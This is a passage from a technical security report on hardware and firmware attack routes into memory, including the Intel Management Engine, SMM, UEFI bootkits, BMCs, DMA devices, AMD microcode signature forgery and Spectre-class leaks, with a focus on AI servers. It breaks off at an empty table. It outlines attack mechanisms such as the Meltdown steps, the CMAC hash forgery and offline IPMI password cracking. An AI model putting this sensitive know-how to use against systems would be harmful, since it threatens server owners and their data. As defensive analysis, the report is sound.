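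Intel rates the flaw as medium (6.8 out of 10), while the Trusted Computing Group, a standards body, rates it as high (8.5). Both organizations assume serious damage to the integrity of the vulnerable machine and of other systems that depend on it. The Trusted Computing Group also assumes a serious loss of confidentiality, while Intel assumes none. Under either rating, a forged report could deceive someone who uses it to decide whether a remote server is safe.

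### What attackers have done with it

The best-documented case of misuse involves PLATINUM, a hacking group active in Southeast Asia. Its targets have included government agencies, defence contractors and telecommunications companies, according to Threatpost. In June 2017 Microsoft reported that the group's file-transfer tool was sending data through AMT's serial-over-LAN channel, which normally gives an administrator a text console on a distant machine. The channel works independently of the operating system, so a firewall on the infected computer cannot detect the traffic. Microsoft knew of no earlier malware that had misused the channel.

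Microsoft and Intel examined PLATINUM's tool together and found that it exploited no flaw in AMT. Paganini (2017) notes in *Platinum hackers leverages Intel Active Management tools to bypass Windows firewall* that the group had already broken into the networks where it used the tool, and that the tool required administrative credentials. PLATINUM used the channel to move files unseen, which is different from using the ME to read memory.

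The Conti ransomware gang's internal chats began leaking in February 2022, and Eclypsium's *Conti Targets Critical Firmware* analysed the discussions of the ME in them. SecurityWeek reported that Conti's developers sent large numbers of test commands to the interface between the ME and the host, looking for undocumented functions and flaws. They planned to take over the ME, use it to rewrite the flash chip, and install code in System Management Mode that could alter the kernel. They had a proof of concept by June 2021, according to The Hacker News (2022). The attack still required another way into the computer first, such as phishing.

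The chats are good evidence that criminals considered the ME worth attacking. A proof of concept does not establish that Conti ever used the method on a victim, and the group planned to use the ME to reach the flash chip, not to copy memory.

No public report appears to document anyone stealing a victim's memory through the ME outside a laboratory. After so many years, this should offer some reassurance, but not much. Security software on the main CPU cannot inspect the ME, so such an attack could go unnoticed for a long time. Attackers may also rarely bother, because someone who already has administrator rights can usually read memory by easier means.

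### What me_cleaner and the HAP switch turn off

There is no officially supported way for an ordinary owner to disable the ME. Two unofficial methods exist, and people often combine them.

The open-source tool me_cleaner removes most of the Management Engine (ME) firmware from the flash chip. Intel signs the firmware's modules separately, so the tool can delete some without invalidating the signatures of the rest. The ME is supposed to shut the computer down after 30 minutes if it detects damaged firmware, but in 2016 the me_cleaner project found that certain changes put the ME into an error state in which the shutdown never happens.

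The second method is the High Assurance Platform (HAP) setting, which Ermolov and Goryachy discovered in August 2017. It makes the ME stop most of its work after starting the main CPU. The setting exists in ME version 11 and later, and me_cleaner can turn it on. Older versions have a similar setting called AltMeDisable. Changing either usually requires connecting a programming device to the flash chip, and Eclypsium advises against trying it on an important computer.

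Both methods can remove AMT and its network functions, the part of the ME that a remote attacker could most easily reach. They can also disable useful services such as the emulated TPM and copy protection for films. Neither method fully disables the ME. Its processor stays connected and still runs the ROM, the kernel and BringUp at every start, because the main CPU cannot start without them. The methods therefore did not protect against INTEL-SA-00086, whose main flaw was in BringUp, and they cannot repair the ROM.

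Several laptop makers, including Purism and System76, have nevertheless sold machines with the ME restricted by these methods. Dell offered some machines with an "ME Inoperable" option intended for military, government and intelligence customers, but did not explain how it worked.

### The backdoor charge

Libreboot, an open-source boot firmware project, raises one of the broadest objections to the ME. In a statement that Eclypsium quotes, it describes the ME as having "complete access to and control over the PC", including its open files, keystrokes and screen, along with an insecure network interface. This is partly right, since AMT can take over a screen and keyboard, Stewin's logger captured keystrokes, and the 2017 login bypass shows that the network interface was insecure. But the description combines what AMT offers on business machines with what hostile firmware could do on any machine,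 and it leaves out the limits that VT-d can place on memory access. The objection is mainly about what the ME is able to do, and a hidden computer with this much power gives owners reason to worry whether or not anybody built it for spying.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, made a narrower case in May 2017, soon after the login bypass became public. It asked Intel for a minimum of transparency and user control, and warned that Intel processors might otherwise be unsuitable for critical infrastructure. This argument applies even if Intel has acted honestly, because owners cannot inspect the ME's source code or remove it, and must wait for Intel and their computer's manufacturer to fix any flaw. The discovery of INTEL-SA-00086 a few months later strengthened the EFF's case.

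Intel has said that it does not put backdoors in its products, and that its products do not give it access to a computer without the user's permission. This denial is weak evidence, since a company with a secret arrangement would presumably say the same.

Outside researchers have been able to check part of the Management Engine. Positive Technologies worked out the compression that hid version 11's code, unpacked its modules and later read the ROM of a newer generation. The flaws they have published are errors in programming and design. PT SWARM calls the security architecture "highly reliable" in principle but argues that Intel implemented it badly. Intel's own employees found all the flaws that Intel disclosed in the four advisories of 2025 and 2026. None of this rules out a deliberate flaw made to look like a mistake, but a claim that one exists would need its own evidence.

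The HAP switch is the most suggestive item because of its origin. Intel confirmed that it added the setting for equipment manufacturers whose customers were evaluating the US government's High Assurance Platform programme, which the National Security Agency (NSA) led. So at least some government buyers wanted most of the ME turned off, and Intel gave them an option it did not document for everybody else.

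The NSA may have known of a backdoor and wanted to protect its own machines from it. Or, like any agency with secrets to protect, it may have wanted to turn off any network-connected component it didn't need. The second explanation requires no backdoor, and the ME's record of flaws makes it sensible. The switch itself gives nobody access to anything, but it supports the EFF's complaint, because if some customers had good reason to want the ME off, others could reasonably want the same.

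PT SWARM's accusation concerns a different component, the Intel Debug Launch Module (IDLM). The ROM normally erases the fuse values before it runs any other firmware, but PT SWARM found that it skips this step when it launches IDLM. Intel does not include the module in the firmware it distributes to computer manufacturers, and the researchers believe that Intel's engineers use it to diagnose hardware failures. They call the module "a real backdoor" because Intel's staff could use it to extract the fuse values from any machine and decrypt the data that the machine's emulated TPM protects. They think Intel might even be able to do this remotely, through the firmware update mechanism.

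The exception in the ROM is intentional, so it is stronger evidence of a backdoor than a programming error would be. But PT SWARM write that they have never seen an IDLM module, so they know what the ROM would let one do but not what Intel's module actually does. Their suggestion that it could be used remotely is conjecture. There is no evidence that Intel created the exception to get at customers' data, and debugging is a plausible reason for it. IDLM is therefore better described as a privileged debugging feature that Intel could abuse, or that a government might compel Intel to abuse.

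How much this adds to Intel's existing power is a separate question. Intel holds the signing keys, so it could in theory also sign a malicious version of the ordinary firmware. That version would receive only derived keys, while IDLM could reach the fuses those keys are derived from, which a later update cannot change. PT SWARM advises against relying on Intel's emulated TPM for disk encryption keys, which makes sense for anyone who considers Intel a possible attacker.

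In October 2024, the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body close to the country's internet regulator, called for a security review of Intel products sold in China. It complained of frequent vulnerabilities and unreliable chips, described the ME as a backdoor, and cited the HAP switch as a sign that the NSA could protect its own systems while leaving everyone else's exposed. Intel replied that it prioritized product safety and quality and would discuss the matter with the authorities.

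The association based its technical case on flaws and features that researchers had already made public. These show that the ME has had serious vulnerabilities and that a US government programme led to a way of turning most of it off, but not that the NSA has ever entered a computer through it. To support that claim, the association would need something like a captured implant that used a secret ME function, a document describing the arrangement, or code in the ME that grants access for no legitimate purpose.

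## System Management Mode, boot firmware, management controllers and device memory access

System Management Mode (SMM), boot firmware, baseboard management controllers (BMCs) and devices with direct memory access (DMA) can also reach memory outside the operating system's control. The evidence of real attacks is better for boot firmware and BMCs than for the Management Engine.

### System Management Mode

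SMM code starts when the processor receives a system management interrupt. The chipset might send one because the processor is overheating, and software can trigger one by writing to a particular hardware port. The processor's cores save their state and run a handler that the boot firmware installed. When the handler finishes, the cores restore their state and the operating system resumes. The operating system cannot block these interrupts. It may detect the missing time, but it can't determine what the handler did.

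The System Management Mode (SMM) handler sits in SMRAM, a reserved part of main memory. The memory controller blocks access to SMRAM unless the CPU is in SMM, so even the kernel can't read it, although SMM code can read the kernel's memory. The boot firmware's lock should keep SMM's configuration fixed until the next restart.

Enrique Nissim and Krzysztof Okupski of the security company IOActive found that code in ring 0 on AMD processors could change SMM's configuration even with the lock on. They called the flaw Sinkclose. AMD's August 2024 bulletin, *SMM Lock Bypass*, lists it as CVE-2023-31315.

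The processor keeps SMM's settings in special registers that kernel code can address. Some of them stayed writable after the firmware set the lock, according to Cyber Security News' *AMD Sinkclose Vulnerability Lets Attackers Most Privileged Portions Of a Computer*. One setting supports old devices whose addresses overlap with SMRAM. While it is on, the processor still fetches SMM's instructions from SMRAM but sends its data accesses elsewhere. An attacker could use this to feed false data to the genuine handler and make it jump to the attacker's code. The abstract of Nissim's talk *AMD Sinkclose* estimates that the flaw went undetected for nearly two decades.

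AMD's list of affected products includes the first four generations of its EPYC server processors, many Ryzen PC processors and the MI300A, an accelerator that combines CPU cores with a GPU. EPYC owners could load a microcode patch without replacing the boot firmware, but PC owners had to wait for their computer's manufacturer to distribute new firmware. AMD was still releasing fixes for embedded processors in October 2024.

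To exploit Sinkclose, an attacker must already control the kernel, which is enough to read most programs' memory. Running code in SMM also lets the attacker hide it and bypass protections that the kernel cannot turn off. On a cloud server, controlling a guest's kernel would not normally be enough to exploit Sinkclose, because the hypervisor can intercept the guest's attempts to write to the registers the attack uses.

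Code in SMRAM does not survive a restart, because the boot firmware installs a fresh handler each time. An attacker who wants to persist across restarts must also alter the firmware on the flash chip, and SMM access can help with that. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) warns that exploiting SMM flaws in Gigabyte's firmware could disable Secure Boot and Intel's Boot Guard and let an attacker install a firmware implant. Researchers at the firmware security company Binarly found these flaws, which are in the SMM code and not in the processor. A handler must check every address that the kernel passes to it, or the kernel can use the handler to overwrite SMRAM.

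CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of Sinkclose in its assessment, which CIRCL's *CVE-2023-31315* (2024) reproduces. The best evidence that anyone has used SMM against real targets comes from the NSA documents leaked in 2013, which describe two implants that relied on it, DEITYBOUNCE for Dell servers and IRONCHEF for HP servers.

### Boot firmware

UEFI firmware does most of its work before the kernel starts, when no operating system restricts what it can read or write. Most of the firmware stops running once the kernel takes over, so boot malware has to install something that keeps running. It typically alters the boot loader or the kernel in memory, disables the kernel's driver signature check, and loads a malicious driver. The driver runs in ring 0 and can read any program's memory. Security software starts only after the attacker has changed the kernel.

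Some boot malware is stored in the flash chip with the firmware, and some is stored on the disk, in a small partition that holds boot loaders. IlSoftware.it's *Windows aggiornato ma ancora vulnerabile* points out that the disk-based kind is not strictly a firmware implant. A flash implant survives both a new operating system and a new disk, while malware in the boot partition survives a reinstallation only if the installer leaves that partition unchanged.

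In 2018, the security company ESET discovered LoJax, the first UEFI flash implant that researchers caught in use against victims. Kiến Thức's *Microsoft để lọt lỗ hổng Secure Boot suốt hơn 10 năm*, a Vietnamese news report, attributes it to Russian hackers. LoJax added a boot firmware module that wrote a program onto the Windows disk at each start. The flash chip's write protection should have stopped the installation, but some manufacturers had not configured it properly. CosmicStrand, an implant that researchers described in 2022, altered the Windows kernel in memory during start-up.

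Secure Boot is meant to keep altered boot loaders from running. The firmware checks each boot program's signature against a list of certificates it trusts and a list of certificates and programs it must refuse. But an old program with a known flaw still passes this check until somebody revokes it. The ME had a similar weakness in 2017, when it still accepted its old, vulnerable firmware.

BlackLotus bypassed Secure Boot by exploiting Baton Drop (CVE-2022-21894), a flaw in the Windows boot manager. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2022 but left the signatures on the old boot managers valid, so BlackLotus could bring a vulnerable copy with it. It then registered its own key so that it didn't need to exploit the flaw at every start. According to IlSoftware.it, criminals were selling BlackLotus for $5,000 in October 2022, and ESET showed in March 2023 that it worked on Windows 11 with Secure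 Boot turned on.

Baton Drop was still useful to attackers four years after the fix. In October 2026, Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) described BlackX, similar boot malware that attackers had used against diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, on computers with Microsoft's updates installed. UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows* explains that the updates did not revoke the old certificate by themselves and that most administrators had to activate the revocation by hand, which few did. Microsoft had some reason for caution, because revoking a certificate can also stop legitimate recovery disks from starting.

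Most Linux distributions start with a shim, a small boot loader that Microsoft signs and that then approves the distribution's own components. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified 11 old shims that let an attacker bypass Secure Boot because they approve outdated boot loaders with well-known flaws. An attacker can copy one of these shims onto any machine that trusts Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party boot software, whatever operating system it runs. ESET demonstrated the attack with Oracle Linux's shim and a boot loader flaw from 2015, without memory corruption or reverse engineering.

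Microsoft revoked the 11 shims in June 2026, but other vulnerable ones may remain. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass*, public records of shim submissions go back only to 2017, and nobody knows how many older shims are still trusted by firmware. The early shims also ignore a newer system that revokes boot loaders by version number.

### Flaws in shared firmware code

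Many computer manufacturers buy their boot firmware from specialists such as AMI, Insyde and Phoenix. These companies build on shared code, so one mistake can end up in machines of many brands.

In late 2023, Binarly described LogoFAIL, a group of flaws in the code that displays a manufacturer's logo at start-up. Firmware from all three specialists had them. An attacker could replace the logo with a malformed image and run code before the operating system loaded, much as Rutkowska's team had done on Intel boards in 2009. Secure Boot didn't stop this because it checks programs, not images. Earlier boot malware of this kind had targeted Windows, but Bootkitty, which ESET analysed in 2024, used one of the LogoFAIL flaws and targeted Linux, which most AI servers run. It was a South Korean student project with no known victims.

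PKfail, which Binarly reported in July 2024, was a failure to manage keys. Whoever holds the private half of a machine's platform key can change the lists that Secure Boot relies on. AMI supplied a test key, labeled with a warning not to trust it, that manufacturers should have replaced. Several of them sold hundreds of models with the test key still in place, and its private half had leaked. An attacker with that private key and administrator access could make Secure Boot accept any boot malware. The warning label suggests that the shared key was a result of carelessness rather than a deliberate backdoor.

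More flaws in shared code appeared in 2026. BugsToday's *Secure Boot Can Be Bypassed From UEFI Shell* (2026) covers a September CERT/CC notice about the UEFI shell, a diagnostic command line that some manufacturers leave in the flash chip. One of its commands can change physical memory. The firmware is supposed to remove the shell from the boot options when Secure Boot is on, but some versions from AMI, Insyde and Cisco leave duplicate entries behind, so an attacker who can edit the boot settings can still start it.

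A more serious flaw, CVE-2026-97631, became public the next month. It affects EDK II, the open-source toolkit used to build much of the industry's UEFI firmware. Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google found the flaw, a buffer overflow rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity that could let a remote attacker run code during start-up. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reports that the researchers had arranged to keep the flaw private until January 2027, but AMI published a fix that revealed the details. Attackers could study the fix immediately, while server owners had to wait for each manufacturer to build and distribute new firmware. TechRadar knew of no attacks at the time.

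### Baseboard management controllers

A BMC has its own processor, memory and flash chip, and usually runs its own copy of Linux. In *Lights Out*, a study of BMCs from many manufacturers, Moore (2026) reports that someone with a single login can control the server's keyboard, screen, power and boot disk, and replace its firmware.

AMI also makes MegaRAC, the BMC firmware in many brands of server. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes a flaw in MegaRAC's login check, CVE-2024-54085. MegaRAC trusted certain requests if they came from the server it was managing. It identified the source from a header that the sender writes, so a remote attacker could pose as the server and get full administrative access without a password.

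Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. On 25 June, CISA made it the first BMC flaw in its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to act. The listing is good evidence that somebody used the flaw, but there is no public account of what they did with it. Eclypsium suspected Chinese state espionage groups, according to aggregoctt's *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, a copy of an Ars Technica report. The groups Eclypsium named have attacked firmware before, which makes them plausible suspects but doesn't connect them to these attacks.

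#### From the BMC to the server's memory

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws in AMI's BMC firmware and nine working exploits. After taking over the BMC, the security researchers used its remote keyboard and screen to change the boot loader's settings and got a command prompt on the server without a server password.

The team also found that the BMC could read and write the flash chip that holds the server's boot firmware, and used this access to turn off Secure Boot. An attacker who does the same can start an altered kernel and read memory through the main CPU, whose memory accesses the IOMMU does not restrict.

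Some BMCs can also read the server's memory directly. HPE's iLO 4 does this through a 16 MB window, which researchers used in 2019 to recover the encryption keys of the NotPetya malware from a locked server. Other researchers demonstrated similar access from Dell's iDRAC the same year. The server needs no special software for these reads, and its operating system cannot detect them.

Moore found direct access harder on Supermicro servers with ASPEED controllers. The attacker has to change protective settings on the BMC and then restart the server. The restart erases any model in memory, but the attacker could wait for it to load again. A properly configured IOMMU can block the reads. But if a hypervisor has given the BMC's device access to a guest's memory, the attacker can still reach that memory.

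In an AI server, the BMC also monitors the GPUs' temperature and power use. Eclypsium warns that an attacker could use a compromised BMC to damage hardware with excessive voltage or make a server restart endlessly, which could wreck an expensive training run. GPUs and network cards share a management bus with the BMC, and Moore found that the bus accepts any connected component without further authentication. A counterfeit or compromised card could therefore attack the BMC.

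No published attack appears to have copied model weights out of a GPU's memory over this management bus. An attacker would probably find it easier to take over the server's operating system, whose driver controls the GPU and handles the weights as they load.

#### How long a BMC implant lasts

Reinstalling the server's operating system or replacing its disks doesn't change the BMC's flash chip, so an implant there survives. iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, also survived firmware updates by simulating them and keeping the infected firmware in place. It could wipe the server's disks on command.

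Attackers can also use the host to compromise the BMC. On many servers, anyone with root access to the operating system can administer the BMC through an internal channel without a BMC password. This is dangerous when a cloud company rents whole servers to one customer after another. Eclypsium's Cloudborne research showed in 2019 that a customer could install malicious BMC firmware that stayed on the server for the next customer. A customer who did this would have much the same powers as a malicious host operator. Moore reports that providers of such servers disable the internal channel for this reason.

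The baseboard management controller (BMC) should accept only firmware with a valid signature from its manufacturer. Moore found several ways around this check. One controller read its verification key from a file that an attacker could replace. Another restored an unsigned configuration archive, which an attacker could use to add a file to the start-up process.

#### Exposed controllers

BMCs should be on a separate management network, but tens of thousands are reachable from the internet. Many use IPMI, an old management protocol in which the BMC sends a value calculated from the account's password before the user has authenticated. An attacker can collect that value and test password guesses against it offline. The IPMI 2.0 standard requires this, so no patch can remove it without violating the standard.

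In May 2026, the security company Lava found 36,872 exposed controllers, of which 24,650 gave out such values, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Lava judged that attackers could recover about 30% of the passwords from common word lists or predictable factory formats. Even unique factory passwords can be weak. Supermicro's consist of ten capital letters, which gives

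26^10 ≈ 141 trillion possibilities.

Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) estimates that eight GPUs could try all the candidate passwords in about an hour. Lava recovered the factory passwords of two servers at a US GPU rental company whose policy permitted such tests. The company closed the exposure after Lava reported it.

Moore's August 2026 study confirmed 123 flaws across 31 vendors. Most require a login, but he also found four attack chains that do not. Including the new flaws raised the share of management devices that an attacker could enter without a credential from 2.0% to 22.9% on the internet, and from 8.3% to 29.2% on companies' internal networks. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* gives higher starting figures, 8% and 12%, but similar final ones. The increase came from the discovery of new flaws, not from changes to the devices.

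Some of the flaws are in OpenBMC, open-source firmware used in NVIDIA's BlueField network processors, Supermicro's newest servers and machines at Google and other large cloud companies. An attacker could request an invalid privilege level at login, which made the BMC check the password against a default key in OpenBMC's code. Every product that includes this code may need a fix.

Server owners know about the BMC and usually want it, so "privileged feature" describes it more accurately than Moore's phrase, "effectively a sanctioned backdoor". A fixed password in Supermicro's firmware is less clear-cut. The company added it deliberately, apparently as a defence, to stop the BMC from giving out values derived from real passwords, but it became a way to log in.

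### Devices that read memory by DMA

A hostile DMA device may be something an attacker plugs in, or a network card or accelerator already in the server whose firmware the attacker has taken over.

Thunderclap, a 2019 study led from the University of Cambridge, examined attacks through Thunderbolt and similar ports. Thunderbolt lets an external device use DMA much as an internal card does. The team built a device that imitated a network card closely enough for the operating system to load a driver and share memory with the device. Windows made little use of the IOMMU at the time.

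The team could also attack systems that did use an IOMMU. An IOMMU grants access to whole pages, so a page containing a network buffer could expose other kernel data stored beside it. On macOS, the researchers used this to take control of the machine. On Linux, their device could bypass the IOMMU by marking its requests as already translated. Operating system developers have since tightened these protections, but the study showed that even with an IOMMU turned on, the kernel must limit what it shares with devices.

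The kernel can't protect memory before it has started. The IOMMU's tables are normally in main memory, so the boot firmware first has to get the memory working, then fill in the tables and switch the IOMMU on. If the firmware leaves this to the operating system, a device can read or write memory freely in the meantime. The device could then alter the kernel and no longer need DMA.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (December 2025) describes firmware that reported DMA protection as active without having properly configured the IOMMU. An owner who checked the setting would have seen nothing wrong. The notice lists affected boards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI. AMI replied that the fault was outside its code, which suggests that the board manufacturers introduced it.

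Most of the affected boards are for desktop PCs, but ASUS and Gigabyte also list workstation models, which some people use to run AI models locally. The Hacker News (2025) gives the MSI flaw a severity score of 7.0, and Gigabyte rates its own at 6.8. The scores are lower because an attacker needs physical access. ASUS tells customers to install new firmware and set DMA protection to its highest level, so an owner who only updates may still be exposed. Supermicro reported that its firmware was not affected. CERT/CC listed the status of Amazon, Google, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise as unknown.

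Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of the video game company Riot Games found the problem. Game companies care about DMA because some players cheat with add-in cards that copy a game's memory to a second computer. The same method could copy prompts or keys from an AI workstation, although there seems to be no public report of anyone doing so.

The table compares these routes into memory, with boot malware divided by where it is stored.

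| Route | Access an attacker needs | How long it lasts | What the operating system can detect | Evidence of use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMM | Control of the kernel, plus a flaw in the processor or the SMM code | Until restart, unless the attacker also alters the flash chip | Lost time, but not what the code did | NSA implants described in leaked documents; CISA recorded no exploitation of Sinkclose |
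| Boot malware in the flash chip | Control of the kernel and weak write protection, or physical access | Survives a new operating system and a new disk | Very little, because it runs before the kernel | LoJax in 2018, and later implants such as CosmicStrand |
| Boot malware on the disk | Administrator or physical access, plus a way past Secure Boot | Survives a reinstallation if the boot partition is unchanged | Files in the boot partition, unless the altered kernel hides them | BlackLotus, and BlackX in 2026 |
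| BMC | A password or login flaw, or root access to the server | Survives a new operating system and new disks | Almost nothing inside the BMC | iLOBleed; CISA lists the MegaRAC flaw as exploited |
| DMA device | Physical access, or control of an installed device's firmware | While the device is connected, unless it plants code | Blocked requests if the IOMMU is on; otherwise usually nothing | Cheating in video games; no known theft from an AI system |

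## Microcode flaws, undocumented processor features and hardware trojans

Page tables, the IOMMU and Secure Boot all depend on the CPU executing instructions as its manual describes. Microcode updates can change how the CPU executes them. Design flaws can leak data even when a protection check works correctly, and a manufacturer or saboteur could in principle build a hidden function into the silicon.

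### How a processor loads a microcode update

A core breaks each machine instruction into simpler internal operations. It has fixed circuits for the common instructions and looks up the complicated ones in a microcode ROM, which nobody can rewrite. An update therefore has to divert the core from the ROM. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) describes how older AMD chips do this. The core copies the patch into a small RAM beside the ROM and stores certain ROM addresses in "match registers". When it reaches one of those addresses, it runs the replacement code from the RAM. AMD released its first chips with this feature in 1999 and kept it secret until somebody exposed it in 2004.

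A restart generally clears the patch, so the machine has to load it again each time. Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance* lists the opportunities in order:

1. The CPU looks for an update in the flash chip and loads it before running the first instruction of the boot firmware. Intel prefers this method.
2. The boot firmware can load an update before main memory works. Some features, including SGX, need another load after the firmware has set up memory and System Management Mode.
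3. The operating system loads a newer version if it has one, before it starts any programs or virtual machines.
4. An administrator can load an update on a running server, with all the cores pausing together.

Because the kernel can send the core a patch, the core has to check that the patch is genuine. The older AMD chips verified only a checksum, which catches copying errors but not forgery. AMD's Zen processors, sold since 2017, check a digital signature. The CPU hashes the public key supplied with the patch and compares the result with a value built into the chip. It then hashes the patch and uses the key to check AMD's signature on that hash.

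### EntrySign

Five Google researchers found that AMD had used an unsuitable function for both hashes, a flaw they called EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161). Solar Designer (2025) reproduced Google's advisory on a security mailing list in *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*.

A signature scheme needs a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. AMD used AES-CMAC, a message authentication code, which lets people who share a secret key check that a message hasn't changed. It offers no such protection against someone who knows the key. CMAC processes a message in 16-byte blocks, and apart from a small adjustment at the end, each step is

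C(i) = E(C(i − 1) ⊕ M(i)),

where M(i) is the current block, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and E is encryption with the key. The last C is the output. Anyone with the key can calculate every intermediate value and run E backwards. They can write a different message, then calculate one filler block that brings the chain back to its original value.

Every Zen CPU needs the key for the check, so every chip AMD sold contained it. The researchers found that a Zen 1 processor used an example key printed in a US government standard, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. Solar Designer quotes their explanation that a better key would only have delayed the problem, because somebody could have extracted it from one chip and used it against all the others. AMD could in theory have planted the flaw, but a spy agency would probably not want a key that anybody could look up.

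With the key, the researchers forged public keys with the same hash as AMD's, and patches with the same signature as a genuine patch. Their demonstration changed RDRAND, the instruction that supplies random numbers, so that it always returned 4. The altered instruction also marked each number as invalid, so correctly written software would reject it. A malicious patch could omit that warning and make a victim's encryption keys predictable. According to Tom's Hardware's *You can now jailbreak your AMD CPU*, Google also released a toolkit that lets owners of unpatched processors experiment with their own microcode.

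Google demonstrated the flaw on Zen 1 to Zen 4. AMD added Zen 5 to its bulletin in April 2025, so the affected server processors range from the EPYC 7001 series to the 9005 series. An attacker needs ring 0 access on the host, so a malicious tenant cannot exploit the flaw from inside a virtual machine. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) covers a second identifier, CVE-2024-36347, for the flaw's effects on ordinary systems, including a compromise of System Management Mode.

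#### The effect on confidential virtual machines

EntrySign matters most for SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, which is supposed to protect guests even from an attacker who controls the host's kernel. Memory encryption doesn't help because the core decrypts data before processing it. AMD rates the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 and acknowledges that malicious microcode could destroy a guest's confidentiality and integrity.

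A customer can request an attestation report from the hardware, a signed statement of what the machine has loaded. The report identifies the microcode by a security version number. On an unpatched machine, that number could look normal while forged microcode was running.

AMD's repair replaces the weak hash function with a secure one. The AMD Secure Processor, a separate ARM core that starts before the main cores, installs the new checking routine before they can load a patch. To get the repair, owners need a BIOS update from their computer's manufacturer. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a machine with an old BIOS cannot verify AMD's new signature format, so the last microcode it can load is from October 2025. Owners who skip the BIOS update also miss later microcode fixes for other flaws.

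Google reported EntrySign in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix that December. The two companies announced the flaw in February 2025, after ASUS prematurely mentioned it in its release notes. A guest can confirm the fix from its attestation report, where the SNP firmware version should be at least 0x18 on third-generation EPYC processors (Milan) and 0x17 on fourth-generation ones (Genoa).

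On Milan, a malicious host can now forge that confirmation. AMD derives the report's signing key from a secret root seed through a one-way hash chain, so that old firmware cannot pass as new. Intel uses a similar chain for the Management Engine. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed from a Milan processor without physical access. They ran code on the Secure Processor through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, then exploited missing write protection on the chip's fuses. Anyone with the seed can sign a report for any version, including one with the EntrySign fix. They tested only Milan.

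Intel has had a comparable failure on its low-power chips. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, in March 2026 Mark Ermolov, one of the researchers who broke into the Management Engine in 2017, used arbitrary microcode to extract a root key for SGX from the fuses of a Gemini Lake processor. No update can replace the key, because it is stored in the fuses.

### Leaks that cross isolation without changing it

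Transient-execution attacks exploit the way a core runs instructions early, either out of order or by guessing which way a program will branch. They do not change the page tables or microcode. If the guess was wrong or an instruction was not allowed, the core discards the results. However, the discarded work can leave traces in the cache that an attacker can detect by timing memory reads. These attacks only read data, whereas *StackWarp* (2026) alters a guest's state.

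Meltdown, published in January 2018, is the simplest example. The sequence here follows the outline in *EVAX* (2026). Suppose a byte of kernel memory contains the number 84, and the attacker's program owns an array of 256 pages.

1. The program clears its array from the cache.
2. It tries to load the kernel byte. The page table forbids this, but a vulnerable core passes the value on to later instructions before it acts on the violation.
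3. The next instruction uses the value to pick a page of the array, so the core brings page 84 into the cache.
4. The core acts on the violation and discards the results of both instructions, but page 84 stays in the cache.
5. The program times a read from each page. Page 84 responds fastest, so the byte was 84.

The page-table check eventually blocked the access, so the program never officially received the byte. Operating system developers responded by removing most kernel memory from the page tables used while user programs run. Manufacturers also issued microcode that gave software more control over speculation, according to *ret2spec* (2018).

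Foreshadow, published later that year, exploited a similar delay. When a page-table entry is marked absent, a vulnerable Intel core still uses the physical address in it to search its innermost cache. Researchers first used this to read SGX enclaves, areas of a program's memory that Intel protects even from the kernel, and recovered attestation keys from them. In the cloud, a guest writes its own page tables, so it could put any physical address in them and read whatever another guest or the hypervisor had left in that cache. Hypervisors now clear the cache before switching to a guest, and newer Intel chips fix the flaw in hardware.

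Spectre, published alongside Meltdown, has been harder to fix. In its second variant, the attacker trains the core's branch predictor so that the victim's code briefly jumps to the wrong place and leaks data. Processors would be much slower without prediction, so manufacturers isolate or clear the predictor's records when the core changes privilege level. The main findings of 2025 and 2026 are gaps in those defences.

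*TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan) describes two attacks on branch predictors from 2025. Branch Privilege Injection exploited a delay in how Intel chips update the predictor to let a user program's training affect the kernel. Training Solo made the kernel mistrain its own predictor. A third attack that year, VMScape, let a guest virtual machine read the host's memory. SecurityWeek reports that it worked on all AMD Zen processors and some older Intel ones.

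Trujillo and Yan's own attack, from August 2026, exploits the short interval between clearing the predictor and using it. An ordinary program can schedule a timer interrupt during that interval, and the kernel's interrupt handler then contaminates the predictor again. On AMD's Zen 2, the researchers could read any kernel memory. On Intel chips, they caused mispredictions in the kernel but did not build a complete attack. Intel (2026) responded that its existing guidance covers the behaviour and that it plans no further guidance. AMD planned a kernel patch.

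Branch Target Reuse followed the next month. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, attributes it to the research group VUSec. The attack targets just-in-time compilers, which write machine code while a program runs. When a compiler replaces old code with new code at the same address, the predictor may still hold the old destination and send the core into the middle of the new code. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* reports that the researchers recovered the root password hash from Linux on Intel processors. Linux's developers have released mitigations.

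The speed of each leak determines what an attacker can realistically steal. This table shows how long it would take to leak a 32-byte key and the 140 GB of weights in a model with 70 billion parameters at the published speeds.

| Attack | Published speed | Time for the key | Time for the weights | Source for the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
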